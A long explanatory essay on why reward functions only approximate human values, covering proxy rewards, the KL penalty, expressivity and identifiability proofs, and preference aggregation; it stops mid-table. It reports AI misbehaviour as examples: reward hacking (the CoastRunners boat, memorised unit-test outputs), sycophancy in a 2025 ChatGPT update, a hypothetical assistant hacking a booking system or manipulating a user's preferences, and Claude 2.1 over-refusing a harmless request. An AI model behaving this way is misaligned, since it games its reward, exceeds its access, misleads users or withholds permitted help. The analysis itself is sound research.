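# The limits of reward design: why no reward function captures human values perfectly, and what imperfect rewards teach AI models

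## What a reward function is and how models are trained on one

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a rule called the reward function gives what it did a numerical score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers long used this method mainly for games and control problems. AI companies now also use it late in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People have to choose the reward function, and it usually measures something a little different from what they want.

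*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard example, a system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that this score would reflect the aim of finishing. The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

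Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points for steps on the way to a goal, which make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best, and here it made going in circles the best strategy. The circling was therefore not a sign of poor learning, and a more capable learner would probably have found the lagoon sooner. Some shaping rewards avoid this problem by deducting as many points for going back as they gave for going forward, so a loop earns nothing.

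### Policy, return, true reward and proxy reward

Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. At each step the thermostat reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is its way of acting: for each situation, how likely it is to take each action. One simple policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The return is the total reward over a whole run, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return:

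$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The true reward is the one that would score behaviour exactly as the people concerned value it, and usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the one used in training. In the boat race, the true reward was something like finishing place and time, and the proxy was points for hitting targets. The thermostat's reward is also a proxy, because it leaves out the heating bill, which the people in the room presumably care about. Clark and Amodei thought the problem was general, in that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward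 in a way that does not serve the goal the reward stood for, as the boat did.

### How a language model learns from a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. The model at this point serves as the reference policy. Reinforcement learning then runs as a loop, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in much the same terms as Lambert:

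1. The model receives a prompt from a training set and writes one or more answers.
2. A grader scores each answer. The grader may be a person, another model or a program.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that higher-scored answers become more likely and lower-scored ones less likely.
4. The cycle starts again with new prompts, or with the same ones. In many runs a penalty holds the model near the reference policy throughout.

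Usually, a complete run consists of one prompt and one answer. The whole answer gets a single score, so the return equals that score. Agents, which use tools over many steps, may get their score only at the end of a long task.

Training in this loop can only raise or lower the odds of things the model already does some of the time, because nobody shows it a right answer. Lambert points out that if a model solves a problem every time, or never, all its answers score the same and it learns nothing. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves in roughly 20% to 80% of attempts. The same mechanism applies to bad habits, so if flattering answers score slightly higher than blunt ones, for whatever reason, flattery becomes more common.

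*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the standard objective for training on human feedback. In slightly simplified notation it is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ whose answers $y$ to prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ earn the highest average reward, after a deduction for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The deduction is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to write a given answer, averaged over the answers the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree,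 and large when the new policy favours answers that were unlikely under the reference policy. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the deduction for a given divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how training "tilts" the reference policy toward high-reward answers. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores one point higher. After training, the higher-scoring answer is 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. When the penalty is weak, even a small scoring error can therefore determine what the model does. An answer that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its score.

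An early use of the penalty in language models was in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where it kept the policy within the range where the learned reward was valid and, in some tasks, also kept the text coherent and on topic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it at every token to reduce overoptimisation, which is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

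*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, not the direction of the change. The penalty depends only on the old and new policies, so a shift toward correct answers is penalized as much as an equal shift toward wrong answers that the grader accepts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a proxy can do without repairing the proxy.

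Lambert reports that most training on human feedback still includes the penalty as of 2026, but that many developers of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have removed it. They did so because their training runs had grown longer, their rewards seemed less prone to overoptimisation, and they wanted the model to explore further. Without the penalty, the quality of the reward matters more.

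### Where the reward comes from

The oldest source of rewards is a scoring rule that someone writes by hand, like the thermostat's rule or the points system in CoastRunners. This suits goals that a program can measure directly, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for "a clear and helpful explanation of opportunity cost".

For goals of that sort, developers ask people to compare answers and then train a reward model to predict the verdicts. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

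$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

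The data are noisy. Casper and colleagues cite three earlier projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. The trained reward model also scores any text it is given, including text unlike anything the annotators saw.

Users' ratings are cheaper to collect. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear.

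An AI model can do the grading instead, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt asking for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. It has hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, and looser principles, such as using engaging language. AI grading scales far better than human grading, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the training target is then one model's approximation of what people value, and the reward has that model's blind spots.

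Some rewards come from automatic checks, which need no judge. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if a program finds 77 in the answer box, and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. Lambert considers models robust to overoptimisation in these domains. Wang and colleagues disagree, because the checks are narrow and ignore how the model reached its answer. For example, Lambert's own illustration tests a Fibonacci function on three inputs, whose correct outputs are 0, 1 and 55, so a function that merely stored those three outputs would earn full reward. Real test suites are larger, but they also cover a finite number of cases.

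Developers generally mix these sources. OpenAI says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for model behaviour, and that users like, among other things. It also says the relative weights of these criteria shape the model's behaviour, so the weighting is part of the proxy too.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about reward design often go straight from "human values are complicated" to "training on rewards will go wrong", which combines three separate claims. The first is that no reward function scores behaviour exactly as people value it. The second is that even if such a function exists, nobody can recover it exactly from people's judgements. The third is that training on an inexact reward makes behaviour worse as measured by the true reward. Casper and colleagues treat the corresponding problems as distinct: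 the difficulty of representing a person's values as a reward, the tendency of reward models to generalise badly even from correct labels, and the hacking of imperfect proxies.

The boat race is relevant only to the question of harm. A reward for finishing place would have been easy to write, so the episode isn't evidence that people's goals can't be written down or learned.

An inexact proxy reward does not always cause harm. If a proxy scores every answer ten points too high, every score is wrong, but training produces the same policy. Clark and Amodei themselves wrote that using a proxy often works well. I think Wang and colleagues conclude too quickly that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of reducing complex human aims to a simple score, because the "proxy gap" they define, the true reward minus the proxy reward, also exists in the harmless ten-point case. Their stricter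 test, whether the proxy ranks answers in the right order, is more useful, though a wrong ranking does no harm if it only affects answers the model never writes.

The usual reason to expect harm is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A score that tracks quality well among ordinary answers may track it badly among the unusual, high-scoring answers that training favors.

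Proofs can bear on all three claims, because they cover every reward function or every policy that meets their assumptions. For example, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that when any policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, raising one reward can lower the other unless the pair is trivial. Such a result does not show how likely training is to arrive at one of the bad policies, or how large the loss would be if it did.

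Measuring the size of the gap between a proxy reward and the true reward requires experiments. A researcher can fix a true reward, hide it from the training process, train a model on a proxy and plot both rewards. Changing one part of the setup at a time then shows what effect each part has. These experiments are artificial, because a true reward that someone can write into an experiment is simpler than what people want from a chatbot, and the models are often small.

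Developers' accounts of their own training runs describe full-scale training with the rewards that shaped a product. But many things change at once in such runs, and the company decides what to publish. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined the new user ratings with changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said only that each "may have played a part".

Outsiders can test released models and repeat one another's tests, but they rarely know what the reward was, so it is hard for them to identify what caused a behavior. In 2023 Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, refused to tell a user how to kill all the Python processes on a server, apparently because of the word "kill". Observers at the time blamed refusals like this on "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks the models' deployment settings, such as the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, also contributed.

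## Can human values be written down, or learned, as one reward function?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number received at each step. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. If it is right, a true reward exists for anything people could want, and the only remaining problem is finding it. Later work has established fairly exactly when the hypothesis holds, which depends largely on how much of the past the reward can take into account.

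### Goals that a memoryless reward cannot express

Reinforcement learning theory usually uses a Markov reward, which scores each step by the current state and action, regardless of what came before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

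Their neatest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Suppose a robot passes two junctions in turn and can go left or right at each. Left-then-right is fine and so is right-then-left, but turning the same way twice is not. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and $c$ and $d$ the rewards for left and right at the second. Then

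$$\underbrace{(a+d)+(b+c)}_{\text{acceptable routes}}=\underbrace{(a+c)+(b+d)}_{\text{unacceptable routes}}$$

Because the totals are equal, the acceptable routes cannot both outscore the unacceptable ones. A designer can make one acceptable route score highest, for example by rewarding left at the first junction with 1 point and right at the second with 1 point. But then the other acceptable route, right then left, scores 0, which is lower than both unacceptable routes.

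Consistency in a chatbot raises the same problem. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on AI safety, Dragan (2024) described a model that was asked the same moral question in two forms: would it make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly? The model said no when told to explain its answer, but yes when told to answer only yes or no. Suppose a developer wants the two answers to agree but doesn't mind which answer the model gives. A reward that scores each answer separately cannot express this, because it has to favour "yes" or "no".

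To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they tested 200 sets with an algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares matter little, though, because the tasks were random rather than human goals.

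Memory removes the difficulty. If the state at the second junction records which way the robot turned at the first, a reward function can reward turning the other way. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar result for reward machines, which are rewards with a small built-in memory. Unlike Markov rewards, they can rank the two mixed policies above the two repetitive ones.

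### When a reward does suffice

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side. They started from a person's preferences among histories (records of everything observed and done) and among gambles over histories, and found five conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to exist:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
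- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

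When all five hold, the value $u$ of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ discounts what follows. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Under temporal indifference, a first step can shrink the gap in preference between two continuations but can't reverse their order. The junction task violates this condition because the person prefers to turn right after a left turn and left after a right turn, so the first turn reverses the order.

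If only the other four conditions hold, a single number for each complete history can still represent the person's preferences, and a designer can set the reward for each step to the change in that number, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. Computing this reward requires a perfect memory of everything so far. That is a serious obstacle for a robot that runs for months, but much less of one for a chatbot, because its grader normally reads the whole answer before scoring it.

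Memory does not help with goals that violate the other conditions. Bowling and colleagues show, for instance, that a goal with a budget can violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels per hour as possible while keeping average energy use within a limit. Plan A delivers one parcel and uses exactly the limit. Plan B delivers three but goes one unit over, so the company prefers A. Plan C delivers nothing and uses two units less than the limit. If a coin flip decides between A and C, or between B and C, both mixtures stay within the limit on average. The mixture with B delivers more, so the company now prefers the option with B over the one with A.

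In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined three kinds of goals that people have. For the first kind, which combines several objectives, they proved that a single Markov reward can represent the combination only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes "put safety first and use speed to break ties", "judge each policy by its worst score" and "go as fast as possible once safety passes a threshold".

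Aversion to risk is also hard to capture in a reward function. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists describe this preference with a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward reproduces such a curve over total return, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the system has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores.

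Their last family is modal goals, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses this goal, but no single reward expresses it in all environments. The designer would have to work out in advance which states have no way back, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know.

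The risk theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, but Skalse and Abate point out that the obstacle can disappear in an environment shaped like a tree, where paths never rejoin. Text generation has that shape, because only one sequence of words leads to any given partial answer. A grader can therefore apply any curve or threshold when scoring a finished answer. But a target for average behaviour, such as keeping refusals below 2% of conversations while maximising helpfulness, still can't be written as a weighted sum of rewards. The obstacle is combining the rewards into a single number, since special algorithms can pursue many of these goals by keeping the rewards separate during training.

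### A reward for any one behaviour

An opposing result is easy to prove: any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with showing this, and give a version for Markov rewards in an appendix. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) has a one-line construction for policies that always take the same action in the same state: the reward is +1 whenever the system takes the action the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise.

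This reward is enough for anyone who can name one best policy. At the junctions, most people would accept left-then-right. But writing the reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and someone who knows that could train the system to imitate those actions instead. People turn to reinforcement learning when they can recognise a good result but don't know how to produce it, as with a proof nobody has found yet.

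The construction also doesn't rank imperfect policies sensibly. Skalse and Abate stress that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward has to rank the mediocre ones properly too. Under the ±1 reward, an assistant loses two points whether it misplaces a comma or deletes a database.

### Inferring a reward from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behavior, instead of requiring someone to write it down. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward $R$ plus a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, so more observation alone cannot separate the reward from the planner.

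Now define an anti-planner $-p$, which does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A woman who puts on a coat whenever it is cold may like being warm and be good at getting what she likes, or she may like being cold and reliably do whatever serves her wishes worst. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so even an observer who knew exactly what she would do could not tell from that which one is right. A helper who wrongly concluded that she likes being cold would take her coat away.

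With no assumptions about the planner, any reward fits the observed behavior, because the planner might ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some compatible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes $R$ from $-R$. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the woman values nothing and follows a fixed list of habits, or that she values each thing she does exactly because she does it. Any complete explanation of her conduct contains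 enough information to generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the conduct itself. The absurd ones come close to that minimum because they add only a few lines to the description.

They conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They supported this by pointing to how much detail a sensible explanation must contain. For example, it would have to state how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But the problem of the minus signs does not depend on the conjecture.

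Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. A learner can't get these from observation alone. People can understand what others want because they share such assumptions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A mistake is then evidence of a mental shortcut, not of a desire for the bad result. The paper proposes that this may avoid the identification problem. It would do so by supplying the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said was needed, not by refuting their proof. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar approach, which explains biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved. They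 thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and objected that human goals differ from what evolution selects for.

### When the assumed model of human error is wrong

Training on human feedback already relies on an assumption of this kind. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one, and their mistakes are random. This sensibly rules out the anti-rational rater by assumption, but real mistakes are often not random.

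Dragan gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation. The user sees only the confirmed table and gives a thumbs-up. Every user would make the same mistake, so collecting more ratings only makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward. The same problem arises when a model has learned to mislead its raters, or when a person with an addiction wants to quit but gives ratings in the moment that favour the addiction.

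Dragan recommends that a learner consider a range of possible rewards instead of settling on one best guess. For example, if users liked answers with a few emojis, the learner should stay unsure whether they would like answers full of them. This helps when the data are ambiguous, but not when feedback is systematically biased, because then the data strongly support the wrong reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example of a subtler error, which is mistaking what people choose as a means for what they value in itself. A student may choose a dull course over an enjoyable one for the sake of a career, and a learner that concludes the student likes the course will keep recommending dull ones. In the paper's example, the simulated person judges each state by its long-term prospects, but the learner assumes the choices show what the person values for its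 own sake. Even when this confusion is slight, the best policy under the learned reward earns a true reward of −1, which the paper calls severe misalignment. The proof covers one constructed environment, so it shows that a small modelling error can be disastrous, but not that it usually is.

A capable language model may well have learned that people don't want stolen reservations. In 2024, Dragan worried that developers lacked a reliable way to turn what the model had learned into a training target. She thought asking the model was promising, but an answer that reverses when the question is reworded is a poor basis for a reward.

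### One score for many people

A reward model learns from thousands of raters at once, and even if each of them is perfectly consistent, the group need not be. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people compare answers A, B and C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match every majority preference, a reward would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. Any ranking contradicts at least one majority, and giving all three answers the same score ignores every majority. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such votes.

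*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that, under what it calls mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible responses grows. A chatbot has an astronomical number of possible responses, so under these assumptions a group's preferences among them almost certainly contain a cycle. That cycle does no harm if it involves only poor answers and everyone agrees on a better one.

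The answer most raters prefer can lose even when their preferences don't form a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model fitted to all pairs of answers ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average.

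Suppose 55 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. Each answer's shares of wins add up to 1.10 for A (0.55 + 0.55), 1.45 for B (0.45 + 1.00) and 0.45 for C (0.45 + 0). The reward model puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

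$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins has to get the highest score. In this example B ends up about half a point ahead of A, and the fitted model gets the individual comparisons badly wrong:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
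|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B is a reasonable choice, since no rater ranks it last, while 45 rank A last. The role of C is harder to defend. No rater prefers C to B, yet if the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The reward therefore depends on which other answers happened to be in the data. Raters can also gain by voting tactically. If the 55 raters falsely report the ranking A, C, B, the totals become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and their favourite, A, wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one.

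Other results depend on the setup. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that training on human feedback does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. But the majority for each pair is then just that evaluator's preference, which may not match the wider population's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a failure that seems worse. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, standard fitting methods can rank $b$ above $a$ even though every rater prefers $a$. This result may not apply to large reward models, because they learn their own features.

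Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. If 80 of every 100 users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20 gain 50 units each, the average effect is a gain of 9.2 units. If the 20 gain only two units each, the average effect is a loss of 0.4 units. The comparisons come out 80 to 20 against the information in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish the cases from comparisons alone. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which option is best on average. They also show that if the hidden differences between raters follow the same random pattern for every answer, the reward model does rank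 the answers by average benefit.

They then tested the problem on real data, a set of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help) and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and one trained on the mixture 25.1%. The harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

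Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. The spread is wide where raters applied different standards, and a developer can then judge the answer by the low end of its spread. In the best variant, this cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary mixed model. The experiment measured the reward models' scores and did not train chatbots on those scores.

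Another remedy replaces a fixed ranking with a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a voting method that picks options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. In the three-rater cycle, each answer gets a one-third chance. That treats the raters fairly, but a user who asks the same question twice may get opposite advice.

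### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute an assumption behind everything so far, that what people value shows up in what they prefer. They point out that a preference is a "thin" concept, because it records only that one option ranks above another, not why. Values such as honesty or health are "thick" concepts, which combine description with evaluation. People construct their preferences from such values, often on the spot, so a learner given only the preferences cannot infer how they would extend to a new situation.

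Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be compared on a common scale. For example, a person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, yet not find them equal. If the options were equal, a small bonus for emigrating, say $100, should decide the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues from the axioms that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

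Preferences also change, and AI systems can change them. In another of Dragan's restaurant examples, the assistant persuades the user to want a different restaurant instead of admitting that the first one is full. The satisfied user gives a thumbs-up. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish an assistant that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. It adds that people hold preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that the data don't determine which level should count.

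Critics disagree about what should replace preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards for a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. The workshop paper *Position* (2026) proposes using people's aspirations instead, and suggests this would favour accuracy over flattery. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same criticism of preferences and quotes Arvan's (2024) much bleaker verdict that alignment is a "quixotic and potentially dangerous fantasy". The argument about incomparable values doesn't support so strong a claim. If developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to follow a role's standards, a grader still has to turn those standards into scores, so the reward is still a proxy, though for something other than preferences.

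The best reply to these objections is that a reward only needs to be good enough. In the emigration case, a reward can rank one country above the other without contradicting the person's beliefs, as long as it respects every preference they do have. An assistant that followed it would never pick an option the person considers worse. The person would lose the chance to make the hard choice themselves, but the assistant can avoid that by asking.

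Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a procedure for such tasks. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, an algorithm selects a small set of terms that covers them, and answers to preference questions narrow the range of weights. The resulting reward is a weighted sum, so the procedure works only where a weighted sum suits the task.

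Skalse and colleagues discuss two definitions of "good enough." Their own is very strict and requires that no change of policy raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The other, from Brown and colleagues (2020), requires that the trained policy's true value be close to the best possible in every state. A policy can meet this standard even if the proxy reward it was trained on fails the first.

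### What is impossible and what is only difficult

Four of these results are proofs of impossibility, but each applies to a particular kind of reward or evidence, and each leaves a way out:

| Impossible | Established by | What would get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing certain tasks with one Markov reward | Abel and colleagues; Skalse and Abate | Memory for some tasks, separate rewards for others |
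| Identifying a reward from conduct alone | Armstrong and Mindermann | Assumptions about how people err |
| Respecting every majority when preferences form a cycle | The three-rater example | A rule for whom to overrule, or a lottery |
| Always finding the best option on average from comparisons | Siththaranjan and colleagues | Evidence of how much people care |

The other arguments show only that capturing human values in one reward function is difficult. Nobody has proved that a sensible account of human error must be far more complex than an absurd one. The theorem about means and ends applies to one environment, and Dragan's cases show how feedback goes wrong but don't measure how often. The result that cycles are nearly certain depends on assumptions about how people's preferences vary.

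A single number provably cannot represent incomparable options or a cycle of majorities. Experiments and everyday experience leave little doubt that people's values contain such gaps and conflicts, so no reward function matches human values exactly. This argument doesn't establish the size of the mismatch, which could be negligible for a thermostat and large for an assistant that advises millions of people.

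## Proofs about whether an imperfect reward can be safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues proved that hardly any proxy reward meets their strict standard of safety, which is that the proxy and the true reward must not form a hackable pair. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. Ties do no harm, so a pair stays safe if a switch raises one return and leaves the other unchanged.

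A pair of rewards is obviously safe if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. For example, a proxy that scores every answer ten points too high is equivalent to the true reward. Whether any other proxy can be safe depends on which policies the system can follow.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

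The example in the paper is a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Each room carries a fixed reward, and the return is the sum over the rooms the robot cleans. A designer might simplify the true reward by leaving out a room, or by ignoring differences between rooms. Both shortcuts are safe with some numbers and unsafe with others (rewards are in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen):

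| True reward | Proxy reward | A change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
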